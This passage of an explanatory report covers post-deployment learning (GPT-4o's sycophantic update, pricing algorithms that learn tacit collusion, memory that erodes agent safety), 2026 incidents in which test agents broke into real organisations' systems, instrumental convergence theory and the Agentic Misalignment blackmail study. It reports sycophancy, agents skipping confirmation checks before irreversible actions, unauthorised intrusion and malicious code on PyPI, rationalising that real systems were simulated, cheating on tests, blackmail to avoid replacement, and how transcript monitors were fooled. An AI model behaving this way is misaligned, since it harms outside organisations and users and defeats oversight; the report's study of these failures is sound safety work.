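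Whether a narrow or a general model adds more danger also depends on who is using it. An amateur who doesn't know where to start would probably gain more from a general-purpose model that can explain things and answer questions, while an experienced virologist may gain more from a specialised tool that raises the share of designs that work.

This matters for policy because many proposed safeguards apply only to general-purpose models. Kaelber expects that slowing the development of these models or strengthening their safeguards would do less against biological threats than against cyberattacks. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* explains that the Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to assess biological risk. That category may not include specialised design tools.

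Other proposals deal with the tools more directly. Doni Bloomfield, a law professor at Fordham University, and his colleagues recommend restricting access to the training data most likely to teach a model how to make viruses more dangerous. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND have built a risk index for biological tools. The index, described in *BioTIER* (2026), covers a tool's capabilities, potential for misuse, accessibility and technological maturity.

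That list leaves out the number of tasks a tool can do, and probably should. A regulator using these criteria could quickly set aside most narrow systems and concentrate on the few that can design toxins or pathogens. General-purpose models would still need attention, especially those that can guide a user through the laboratory work.

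## Learning after deployment: ChatGPT's April 2025 update and pricing algorithms

Robodebt's program and the molecule-designing model MegaSyn did not change during use unless somebody edited them. Many other systems change in response to the data they process in use. This learning after deployment can improve a system without anyone rewriting it, but it can also produce behaviour that nobody asked for or tested.

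### Three ways to learn in use

In continuous learning, a system adjusts itself after each case or every few minutes, as some pricing programs do. In periodic retraining, the developer collects data from users, trains a new version on it and releases that version, which stays fixed until the next release. With stored memory, the model's weights never change, but the scaffold saves notes on past conversations and gives them to the model along with the next task. So someone who asks a chatbot for short answers in March may still get them in June.

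The main practical difference is what the developer can test. A retrained model is a finished version, so the developer can test it before anyone uses it. A system that learns continuously may have no version that lasts long enough to test. If a model has stored memory, the developer can test it with the memory empty, but each user then fills that memory differently.

The leading language models seem to learn after deployment mainly through retraining and memory. By May 2025, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fisac and colleagues, 2026) explains that agents also increasingly keep notes from one session to the next, and that in current systems they write these notes themselves. There seems to be no public account of a leading model that changes its weights continuously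 while people use it.

### The update that flattered people

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI replaced the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT with a more sycophantic one. A sycophantic model pleases its user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. The new version flattered people, agreed with their doubts, stoked their anger and encouraged rash decisions. OpenAI acknowledged that this could be dangerous for people's mental health, especially because many had begun to use ChatGPT for very personal advice.

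OpenAI has explained how users' ratings contributed. To make an update, the company takes a model that has already learned from a large body of text and trains it further on good example answers. Then it uses reinforcement learning, in which the model answers a prompt, several reward signals score the answer for things like correctness, safety and whether users like it, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

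In an invented example, a user asks about a plan to leave a steady job and sell hand-painted umbrellas. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the main reward signal and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal counts for 70 per cent of the total and user ratings for the rest, the honest answer scores higher, at 0.68 to 0.62. If the main signal's share falls to 60 per cent, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.66 to 0.64, and training pushes the model towards flattery even though nobody has told it to flatter anyone.

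OpenAI believes that something like this happened. Its early assessment was that the changes in the update had together weakened the main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The changes included the ratings and adjustments to how the model used memory and newer data, and each had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's shorter first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither account shows how much of the problem came from the ratings alone.

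### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI had tested the new version on fixed sets of questions, checked whether malicious users could get harmful help from it, and asked experts to try it out. It had also run an A/B test, giving a small share of users the new model and comparing their reactions with everyone else's.

The results on the fixed questions were generally good, but none of the tests used to decide whether to launch measured sycophancy. Users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. However, that test was poorly suited to detecting sycophancy because it counted thumbs-up ratings, among other measures, and a model that had learned to earn approval would score well on those.

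Some of the experts reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy before but had not specifically asked the experts to look for it. The company weighed their unease against the good numbers and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

OpenAI noticed the problem over the weekend. Late on Sunday 27 April it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let such behavioural problems block a launch.

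This correction was fairly easy because the update came from retraining and OpenAI still had the old weights. But OpenAI could not undo advice that people had already acted on, and with so many users, the model could give a lot of bad advice in a few days. The update is also a mild case of learning after deployment, because people at OpenAI chose the new reward signal, saw the test results and approved the release. When a pricing program learns continuously, its owner does not approve each change before it takes effect.

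### Programs that learn to keep prices high

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulates a market in which two firms sell similar products and each uses a learning program to set its prices. In every period, the programs simultaneously choose from 15 possible prices. Each program has a record of only the two prices from the previous period.

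The programs use a method called Q-learning. Each keeps a table that estimates the long-run profit from charging any of the 15 prices after any of the 225 possible pairs of previous prices, which makes 3,375 estimates. After each period, it updates one of them:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just earned + δ × best estimate for the next period)

Here α is the learning rate, which sets how much weight new experience gets, and δ is the weight on future profits. In the main experiment, α was 0.15 and δ was 0.95. If the old estimate was 5, the program has just earned 0.3 and the highest estimate for the next period is 6, the new estimate is 0.85 × 5 + 0.15 × (0.3 + 0.95 × 6), or 5.15. The program usually picks the price with the highest estimate, but sometimes tries one at random, which it does less often over time.

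Calvano and colleagues measured profits on a scale where 0 per cent is the firms' profit under normal competition and 100 per cent is their profit if they acted as a monopoly. Across a wide range of settings, the programs ended up between 70 and 90 per cent. In the main experiment, the average was 85 per cent with two firms, 64 per cent with three and 56 per cent with four.

High prices alone could mean that the programs had learned badly and were missing chances to undercut each other. To test this, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single period and watched the other. In sessions where both had settled on a price of 1.78, the other program then cut its own price by about 13 per cent, to around 1.54. Prices usually climbed back within five to seven periods. In more than 95 per cent of cases, the program forced to cut its price earned less than it would have without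 the cut. When the researchers removed the programs' memory of past prices, so that neither could respond to a cut, profits stayed close to the competitive level.

Economists call this pattern tacit collusion because the firms keep prices high without an agreement. Nobody instructed the programs to do it, and they exchanged no messages. Competition law mostly targets explicit agreements, so customers could pay more without anyone clearly breaking the law.

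The main weakness of the simulation is how long the learning took. At mid-range settings, the programs needed an average of 850,000 periods to settle, which would be about eight years if they changed prices every five minutes. *Artificial Collusion*, a later critique, argues that Q-learning reaches collusion too slowly to matter to firms, and that the result depends on competitors committing to the same algorithm. Calvano and colleagues accept that the timescale is an open problem, but point out that profits began to rise long before the programs settled, and that faster learning methods exist. The simulation is good evidence that collusion can arise without instructions, but a weak basis for estimating how often it does in real markets.

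### German petrol stations

German petrol stations provide evidence from a real market. They have to report every price change to the authorities, and *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2021) used this data for the whole country from January 2016 to December 2018. AI pricing software became widely available there in 2017.

The researchers didn't know which stations had bought the software, so they inferred it from sudden shifts in how often a station changed its price, how large the changes were and how fast it reacted to rivals. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these shifted within four weeks. About 30 per cent of stations met this test, most of them in mid-2017.

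Comparing stations with and without the software could mislead, because a well-run station might both buy the software and earn more anyway. The researchers therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted it as a stand-in for support from the brand's headquarters, which makes a station more likely to adopt but shouldn't depend on how well that station is run.

They found that adoption raised a station's margin, the gap between the retail and wholesale price, by about 9 per cent on average. Margins did not change significantly at stations with no competitor in their postcode area. Where two stations competed, margins did not rise if only one adopted, but rose by about 38 per cent if both did. Average prices in those markets went up by 4 cents a litre, or €2 on a 50-litre tank.

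In an article on a later version of the study, two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov, put the average rise in margins at about 15 per cent, and at almost 40 per cent in markets where there were two or three stations and all of them adopted. That version used four signs of adoption, and only about 20 per cent of stations qualified as adopters. The final version, which Assad and colleagues published in 2024, keeps the central finding that margins in these small markets rise only if every station adopts. The size of the average effect is therefore less certain than this pattern, which is hard to explain without some change in competition.

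It is less clear that learning caused the change. Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software, which fits the slow learning in the simulation. Stations also became more likely to respond to a rival's price cut by immediately cutting their own prices. But a fixed rule that matched every cut would also discourage undercutting, and owners may simply have taken a year to trust the software. Several stations may also have used the same product, and its supplier could have helped coordinate prices. Clark and Ershov recommend that competition authorities find out which software each station uses.

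### Agents that remember

Researchers have recently begun to test whether AI agents become less safe as they gain experience. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent work through a standard set of software problems three times and write down the strategies that had helped. They then gave it requests for harmful code along with these notes. The agent refused 99.4 per cent of the requests before it had any notes, but only 54.4 per cent with them. The share of requests that produced harmful code rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent, although the model's weights had not changed.

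In another test, the team simulated a customer-service agent that saved its past cases along with the customers' ratings. It behaved acceptably for the first 50 rounds. Within the next ten, it granted an unreasonable refund and got a high rating. From then on it used refunds to earn good ratings, and its safety score fell sharply. The ratings resemble ChatGPT's thumbs-up signal, but no developer chose to reward this agent for popularity, and nobody approved the new version.

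Changing a model's weights can also make it less safe. Shao and colleagues tested models that had trained themselves on tasks they generated, and all of them became less safe, even when the tasks contained nothing harmful. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) explains that ordinary retraining on harmless new data can also disturb the weights that a model's safe behaviour depends on. Agents that write their own tools or code can change in other ways, which belong under self-modification.

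Liang and colleagues studied newer models, including several versions of Anthropic's Claude. In one experiment, a user told an agent to stop asking for confirmation during a minor coding chore, such as deleting an old to-do file. The agent wrote itself a note about the instruction. The researchers then opened a new session and gave it a simulated task with much higher stakes, where it should have asked the user or run a check before doing something irreversible.

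Without notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, the two models the team studied most closely, skipped the check less than 1 per cent of the time. With notes, Sonnet skipped it 66 to 81 per cent of the time, depending on the type of task, and Opus 35 to 58 per cent. In one simulated case, an agent sent a $1.2 million payment run to an unverified account.

The problem starts when the agent writes the note. A user says "no need to check with me" about one clean-up, for example, and the agent records that this person never wants to confirm anything. Of 599 such notes, 93 per cent were broader than the original instruction. More careful notes would not fully solve the problem, because the two models still skipped the check in 10 to 60 per cent of cases when the researchers gave them a full transcript of the earlier session instead.

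Memory can also bring back sycophancy. After a user described a painful event and asked for kindness, Sonnet 4.6 wrote notes that led it to prefer the user's weaker poem in a later choice between two poems 55 per cent of the time, up from 21 per cent. Other notes made a model too critical. After a user complained that feedback was too gentle, Opus 4.7 reported flaws in about 60 per cent of sound arguments, up from about 1 per cent.

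All these experiments used artificial tasks, often designed to expose the fault, so the percentages don't show how often agents go wrong in ordinary use. The size of the effect also varied. In one test on programming tasks, notes raised Claude Opus 4.8's rate of cheating from 29 to 74 per cent but hardly changed Claude Fable 5's. Still, the users in these experiments had done nothing malicious, so a filter that looks for attacks would have found nothing to block.

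### A safety test describes one day

A safety test describes the system on the day of the test. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) treats the rate of unsafe behaviour as a function of the number of past interactions in an agent's memory. A test before release normally measures the rate at zero interactions. If the rate rises later, an accurate test result can still underestimate the rate in the agent that people are using.

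To measure the change, they saved copies of an agent's memory at different points and ran the same set of requests with each copy. They also ran each request without memory, and counted a violation only if memory had caused it. The violation rate tended to rise as memories built up, even though nobody was attacking the agent. In one example, an assistant at a medical practice answers a diabetic patient's question with details from another patient's records.

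Periodic retesting helps with gradual changes like this one, but much less with sudden ones. The customer-service agent would have passed a second test if it had been held at round 50, but failed if it had been held at round 60. Tests of the pricing programs could also be misleading. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new rivals, the programs' extra profit fell from 85 to about 20 per cent, then rose again in less than a tenth of the original learning time. A regulator that tested one of these programs against an unfamiliar rival might find it nearly competitive, although it would soon learn to collude with that rival too.

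Learning after deployment mostly makes a system's behaviour harder to predict from past tests. How much harm follows depends on the system's other properties. An agent that learns to skip confirmation can misdirect $1.2 million only if it has access to the payments, and ChatGPT's flattery mattered because the product had so many users.

### The case for letting systems learn

Freezing every system after its test would create other dangers, because the world keeps changing. Spammers change their wording, and hospitals buy new scanners whose images look different from the ones a model learned from. Engineers call such changes concept drift when they degrade a model's performance.

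Al-Tawaha and colleagues had a related problem when they ran an email assistant on an old mailbox from the American energy company Enron, covering the period before its collapse. Violations mounted even for a version with no memory, which the researchers attribute to the emails becoming more numerous and more sensitive. The increase is only weak evidence of decay, since they plotted a running total, which can't fall.

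Learning can also repair faults, but its effect depends heavily on what the system learns from. Robodebt's program might have stopped sooner if it had been able to learn from the debts that a tribunal set aside. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) found that an agent became safer when its memory included times it had refused harmful requests, although it also began to refuse harmless ones. Memories of carrying out harmful requests made it less safe.

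Simple safeguards recover part of the loss. When Shao and colleagues told their coding agent to treat its notes as references rather than rules, its refusal rate rose from 54.4 to 66.9 per cent, still far below the original 99.4. These are good reasons not to ban learning, but they don't solve the problem of outdated tests. A developer needs a way to let a system change only within limits that somebody has checked.

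### Approving changes in advance

A manufacturer that wants to make an important change to a medical device approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may need to apply again, which is impractical for software that improves every few months. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) lets the manufacturer include a plan for future changes in its original application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

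A plan has three parts. The first describes the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. The second is a protocol for developing, testing and introducing them, covering data, retraining, performance measures and the update procedure. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the manufacturer will reduce the risks. The FDA's 2024 guidance is not legally binding, so a manufacturer may propose another approach that satisfies the law.

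The FDA's example scenarios include software that examines skin lesions. A hypothetical plan for such software might let the manufacturer retrain it once a year on new photographs from clinics. The protocol could require each new version to find at least 92 per cent of the cancers in a sealed set of 2,000 images, with no more false alarms than the old version and no drop in accuracy for any skin tone. If a version failed, the old one would stay in use. Healthcare Dive explains that changes must stay within the device's intended use, so the manufacturer could not use this plan to make the software recommend treatments. Any departure from the plan requires a new submission, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025).

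The FDA has authorised plans of this kind. The EU AI Act also has a rule for high-risk systems that keep learning, and US weapons policy has to address retrained software. Such plans suit periodic retraining particularly well because there is a finished version to test and an old one to go back to. But a plan can only catch faults that its tests measure. If OpenAI had written one for GPT-4o using its tests from early 2025, the April update would probably have passed.

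Stored memory is harder to fit into such a plan because an agent's notes can change after any conversation and differ between users. The developer can't list those changes in advance, but it can limit what they affect. For example, the scaffold could require a person's approval for every large payment, whatever the agent's notes contain.

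## Open-ended goals: AI agents that entered real systems in 2026

An AI agent can go far beyond what its developer intended without learning anything in use. Instructions that name a goal and leave the agent to find the means can be enough. In 2026 several AI companies disclosed that their agents had entered real organisations' computer systems without permission during training or testing. All of the agents seem to have had modest aims. In the best-documented cases they were looking for a short piece of hidden text, and in another the agent was researching the cost of health care.

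### Security tests that reached the internet

Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July 2026, then added a fourth in September and published its investigation, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. All four began as capture-the-flag exercises, which measure how good a model is at hacking. The model gets a fictional scenario and a target computer, and has to break in and find a secret (the flag). The company turns off the safeguards that would normally stop the model from attacking anything, because it wants to know what the model can do without them.

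According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left a connection open. The prompts also didn't specify which systems belonged to the exercise or where the models could look for the flag. In each of the seven runs, the model worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours without human intervention.

Claude Opus 4.7 spent most of its time attacking the right target without finding the flag. Then it came across a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one, downloaded data about the company's users and deleted an account. It attacked this company in four separate runs.

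The test environment automatically shut down an internal research model's target computer after 24 hours. The model went looking for the computer, decided that the internet it had reached was a replica, and broke into another organisation's systems. It stopped when it recognised the name of a real company.

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but a second configuration mistake made the command fail. It tried to give up seven more times during the run, but it also kept searching, got into an outsider's computer and read one person's personal information.

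The incident that worries Anthropic most involved Claude Mythos 5. To reach its fictional target, the model worked hard to publish malicious code on PyPI, the public repository that most Python software comes from. PyPI removed the code within an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. Mythos 5 used login details from one of them to enter a security company's live database. Anthropic believes all 15 systems belonged to security companies that scan new software for threats, so the damage was probably much smaller than it might have been.

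### Evidence that the models discounted

These models write out their reasoning before each action. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the code would be unacceptable if the internet were real. It then concluded that the internet was probably simulated, and it treated later signs that it was real as details of a very elaborate simulation.

To test whether the model could have identified the systems as real, Anthropic showed other copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the run separately. The copies classified 79 per cent of the evidence as coming from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly labelled about 1 per cent of it as real.

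The researchers also replayed parts of the run after editing what the model saw. When they strengthened the signs that the target was real, just before the model committed to its plan, the share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent. But it still went ahead in about 45 per cent of replays, no less often than without those signs. It stopped taking that route only when told explicitly that it had reached a live computer on the public internet, and even then it sometimes looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

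Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It identified the company as real but treated it as part of the exercise. In replays of its run, it engaged with the company's systems in about 69 per cent of cases. Adding a record that showed an established business made almost no difference. A notice on the company's system denying access cut the figure to about 23 per cent, nearly all of it only reading, and a firm note from the operator cut it to zero. Opus 4.7 therefore responded much more to limits on what it was allowed to access than to further evidence that the company was real.

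Anthropic's judgment of the incidents became harsher. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described them as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The September investigation withdrew this reading, which had relied too much on what the models said they believed. It faulted the models for biased reasoning and for recklessness, defined as a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. It found no sign that any of the models had a goal beyond the assigned task, worked with other agents or tried to hide what it had done.

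Companies have reasons to be lenient when they investigate their own products, but Anthropic's second review was unfavourable to the company. The evaluation organisation METR has agreed to investigate independently, with access to the transcripts and to Anthropic's staff. Some of the evidence is still limited. For example, tools that try to read a model's internal state suggested that Mythos 5 had doubts it didn't express, but Anthropic calls these results inconclusive.

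### The Medicare portal and other cases

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent entered parts of an Australian government website without authorisation, although nobody had asked it to attack anything. According to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026), the agent was researching the cost of public health care. It went from the website's public statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, to areas that the government says were not public.

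OpenAI says the agent reached aggregate statistics and the names of internal files. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said in September that it also wrote files to an internal server, but investigators had not confirmed this at the time. Neither side has found evidence that it saw patients' records. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that the breach happened while OpenAI was training an internal model with fewer safeguards than its public products. OpenAI's apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), admits that the company should have handled its response better.

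This breach seems to have done little direct harm, but it is better evidence about ordinary use than the hacking exercises are, because many more people ask agents to research public spending than to break into a computer.

In July, OpenAI disclosed a much larger incident, in which its models escaped from an isolated test and entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* summarises METR's findings that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and that 700 of them took part in the attack. The agents were apparently trying to find out how the test would be scored. OpenAI did not notice the breach for a week, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

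OpenAI has since published more cases, including some in which unreleased models hid errors, misused login details and moved files online (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*). In October the company disclosed four more, two of which it classed as critical (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). Meta and Google have confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests, according to reports by CNN in August and The Indian Express in September.

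Like other collections of known cases, this one is a poor guide to how often agents enter real systems. Anthropic searched about 481 million of its transcripts and found no other case as serious as its four, but many of those transcripts came from tasks where an agent had little chance of reaching a real system.

### Limited ends and open means

Unlike "keep fraud low", the goals in these cases had an end point. Finding a flag is about as limited as a goal can be, because the agent is finished once it has the text. Researching health costs is vaguer, but it still ends in a report. However, these tasks left open how the agent would complete them.

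The legal scholars Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) draw a similar distinction in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*. In their terms, the user of an agent keeps goal autonomy and gives the agent solution autonomy, the freedom to decide how to reach the goal. They argue that solution autonomy makes an agent's actions hard to predict. The 2026 incidents support this argument, since the goals in Anthropic's prompts gave no reason to expect an attack on a company outside the exercise.

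The goals were still open-ended in one respect. The prompts described what success looked like but gave the models no good way to recognise that they had failed, so a task that was impossible to complete had no end point. In three of Anthropic's four incidents, the model turned to outside systems only after the intended route had stopped working.

Anthropic tested this by replaying the internal research model's run with one extra instruction, which let it end the task without penalty if it could justify doing so. In every replay that started when the model discovered its target was gone, it gave up within four turns. In replays that started later, while it was reasoning about whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns only 40 per cent of the time. Permission to stop seems to work much better before an agent has found something else to try.

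Limits on the means also helped, but the effect faded quickly. With no reminder of which systems were in scope, Mythos 5 stopped in none of the replays. It stopped in 90 per cent when it had just read a reminder, but in only 40 per cent when it had taken three more turns after reading it. These replays began when the model was already close to doing harm, so a clear limit at the start of the task might work better than they suggest. Still, a single sentence in the prompt looks like weak protection for a 30-hour run.

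### Why a small goal can favour more access

The usual explanation for this behaviour is that some means are useful for almost any goal. Suppose an agent earns 100 points for finding a flag and nothing for anything else, with no penalty for side effects. Its chance of success is 0.90 if it stays inside the exercise and 0.95 if it also gets into one more computer, so its expected score is 90 without the extra access and 95 with it. An agent that maximises its expected score will therefore take the access, whoever owns the computer, and would do so even if the gain were only a tenth of a point.

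A penalty for breaking into real systems helps only if the agent judges fairly how likely a system is to be real. Suppose an agent gains 5 points by breaking into a system but loses 200 if the system belongs to a real organisation. If it sees a 5 per cent chance that the system is real, it expects to lose 0.05 × 200 = 10 points, which is more than it would gain, so it stays out. If it persuades itself that the chance is only 2 per cent, the expected loss falls to 4 points and it breaks in.

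Mythos 5 did something similar in one of the follow-up interviews. When asked how likely it was that its target was real, it answered 5 per cent. When the researchers asked why it was going ahead anyway, it lowered the figure to 1 or 2 per cent at most. A language model doesn't necessarily do any such calculation before it acts, but the example shows how biased reasoning can make even a correctly set penalty ineffective, because the model can lower its estimate of the chance that the penalty applies.

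Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, made the general argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). Unless designers took special care, he argued, even a robot built only to play chess would try to acquire resources and avoid being turned off, because both would help it win more games. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the idea instrumental convergence. He listed means that serve a wide range of final goals, including self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent and acquiring resources.

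### What Turner's theorem proves

For years the argument rested on examples like the chess robot. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) proved part of it mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. They define power roughly as the ability to achieve many different goals, and ask how often the best strategy leads towards situations that offer more of it.

For example, an agent might have to choose between two doors. The left door leads to a single final state, in which the agent is switched off. The right door lets it choose any one of three other final states. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to assign four different rewards to the four states. The highest reward is behind the left door in 6 of them and behind the right door in the other 18. An agent that always picks the highest reward therefore goes right in three-quarters of the assignments, and so avoids being switched off,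 although nobody rewarded it for surviving.

The theorem extends this to more complicated environments. If the outcomes available after one choice include a copy of all those available after another, the first choice is at least as good for most ways of shuffling the rewards among the states. This result doesn't require the agent to have anything like a survival instinct.

It depends on several other assumptions. The environment has a finite number of states, the agent can see which one it is in, and it follows an optimal strategy. The results about where the agent ends up also require it to care about the distant future almost as much as the present. The most important assumption is that every way of shuffling the rewards counts equally toward "most". Developers don't choose goals by shuffling, and training doesn't produce optimal strategies. A later paper by Turner and Tadepalli (2022)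 relaxed the optimality requirement, but it still counts over possible settings of the agent's goal, so it can't be used to predict which setting a given training process will produce.

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow disputes the conclusion that people draw from such results. He supposes that an agent's desires are chosen at random and uses decision theory to work out which choices this favours. He finds that such an agent tends to leave less to chance, to preserve its desires and to prefer choices that leave it more choices later. But he finds no general bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and he concludes that the biases he does find only weakly support a prediction of catastrophe.

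Gallow's objection seems right about agents in general. If all we know about an agent is that it wants something, we can't infer that it will try to take over anybody's computer. The objection is less reassuring about agents with a known task. The Claude models had to find a secret on a network rather than pursue a random goal, and gaining more access is an obvious way to do that.

The incidents give the theory mixed support. Mythos 5 collected access to systems that were useful to it only as a means to an end, as Omohundro would predict. But the early version of Opus 4.6 tried eight times to end its own task, and the internal research model readily took the exit when it had one. Neither behaved as if it had to keep going to achieve its goal.

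### The blackmail experiment

The best-known controlled evidence about self-preservation comes from *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), an Anthropic study by Lynch, Wright and colleagues. They tested 16 models from several companies as agents with access to a fictional firm's email. In the main scenario, the agent's instructions were to promote American industrial competitiveness. It then read emails showing that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair.

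The researchers varied whether the firm had adopted new plans that conflicted with the agent's goal, and whether the agent faced replacement. When both were true, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail the executive in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. When neither was true, no model blackmailed him. This difference is strong evidence that the situation caused the behaviour.

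Models still resorted to blackmail in the version without a goal conflict, where they faced replacement by a system that would share their goal. Instrumental convergence doesn't explain this well, because the replacement would have pursued the goal just as effectively. The models may instead have been continuing a familiar story in which a machine about to be shut down fights back.

That possibility is close to the main criticism of the study, that the scenario was unrealistic. The agent had few alternatives, and the emails put the threat and the means of blackmail side by side. Lynch and colleagues acknowledged both problems. They also asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. It blackmailed the executive in about 55 per cent of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, but in under 7 per cent of those where it concluded that it was in a test. Recognising the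 scenario as fictional therefore probably did not cause the misbehaviour. However, a model's own account of this is weak evidence of what drives its behaviour, as Anthropic discovered with Mythos 5.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield et al., 2025) criticises research on scheming AI more broadly. It compares this research to the attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language, when researchers read too much into striking anecdotes. It objects to missing control conditions and to talk of what models want. The first objection has less force against the blackmail study, which had a control, but the second applies to almost everyone who writes about that study.

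In *Adapting Insider Risk Mitigations for Agentic Misalignment*, Gomez (2025) repeated the blackmail experiment, running the scenario 66,600 times on ten models. Without any safeguard, the average blackmail rate was about 39 per cent. It fell to about 1 per cent when the agent could report its concern through a channel that guaranteed a pause and an independent review. As when Anthropic gave its research model a way to give up, the agents mostly took an acceptable way out when they had one.

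Newer models also do better without such help. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) reported almost no blackmail in these scenarios, but it also reported that the model often recognised that it was being tested. A well-known experiment gets less useful each time developers repeat it, because they can train against it and models may have read about it.

### Bad test set-ups, excess permissions and capability

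Some security specialists think the 2026 incidents reveal more about careless testing than about agents' goals. McKerchar, in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, a post for the security company Sophos, calls the Hugging Face breach more a story about containment than about an attacker, and draws the same lessons from Anthropic's incidents. A good deal of evidence supports this view. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been properly cut off from the internet. OpenAI has disclosed that its models also reached the internet because of a configuration mistake at the same testing partner, Irregular.

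A bad set-up explains how the agents got out, but not what they did next or why some models behave so much worse than others in the same conditions. When Anthropic built a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted systems, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1, 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 12 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5. Anthropic designed the exercise to provoke bad behaviour, so the absolute figures are probably too high, but all the models faced the same conditions.

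The UK's AI Security Institute also had an incident, with a model it had deliberately given internet access, Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer to approve malicious code.

A related explanation is that the agents could do too much without anyone's approval. In *Anthropic AI Testing Mishap Underscores Need for Stronger Operational Controls, Experts Say*, Simmons (2026) reports that experts want companies to tighten operational controls and manage access more strictly. The explanation fits the evidence well. An agent with open means but no way to reach outside systems could have searched for a flag for 30 hours without finding it or harming anyone.

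Permissions are harder to manage, however, when the agent picks its own means. Someone who knows every step of a task can grant exactly the access those steps require. If the agent chooses the steps, the owner has to grant broader access or check each action. Anthropic tested this kind of checking on its first three incidents, using a filter from its coding product that blocks dangerous actions. The filter would have blocked 66 per cent of Mythos 5's actions and 55 per cent of Opus 4.7's, probably enough to prevent most of the harm. It would have blocked only 7 per cent of the internal research model's actions, perhaps because they looked so much like a normal exercise.

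A separate monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, because it too accepted the model's repeated statements that everything was simulated. When the researchers showed the monitor only the actions and their results, without the model's reasoning, it flagged about 50 per cent.

Capability is clearly part of the explanation. A model that gave up after ten minutes would not have reached PyPI, and the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face escaped through a previously unknown flaw. But the Claude models mostly used basic methods, such as exploiting weak passwords, and more capable models don't always behave worse. In simulated coding tasks that were impossible without leaving a restricted environment, the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave in 70 per cent of runs, while the more capable Mythos 5.1 never tried to.

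Training probably accounts for much of this variation. While developing Mythos 5, Anthropic trained one version partly on impossible tasks, rewarding it only for accepting failure. Employees found a version trained without these tasks more usable, and Anthropic released that one. The company now calls that decision a mistake. In a later experiment, a version with more training on impossible tasks averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with about 4.1 for the released model.

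Rewards for cheating seem to have the opposite effect. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, none of the eight ordinary models tested carried it out, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained in environments that encourage cheating on tests did so in 38 per cent of runs. So the same open instruction can be fairly safe with one model and dangerous with another, and an owner can't tell which from the instruction alone.

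The newer models' improved figures are hard to interpret. Anthropic credits better training, while the AI Security Institute suspects the models may have noticed they were being tested, according to XenoSpectrum. In Anthropic's own simulations, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did serious harm only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were fake, so these tests can't show what the models would do if they mistook a real system for a simulation.

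### Restricting long-term planning agents

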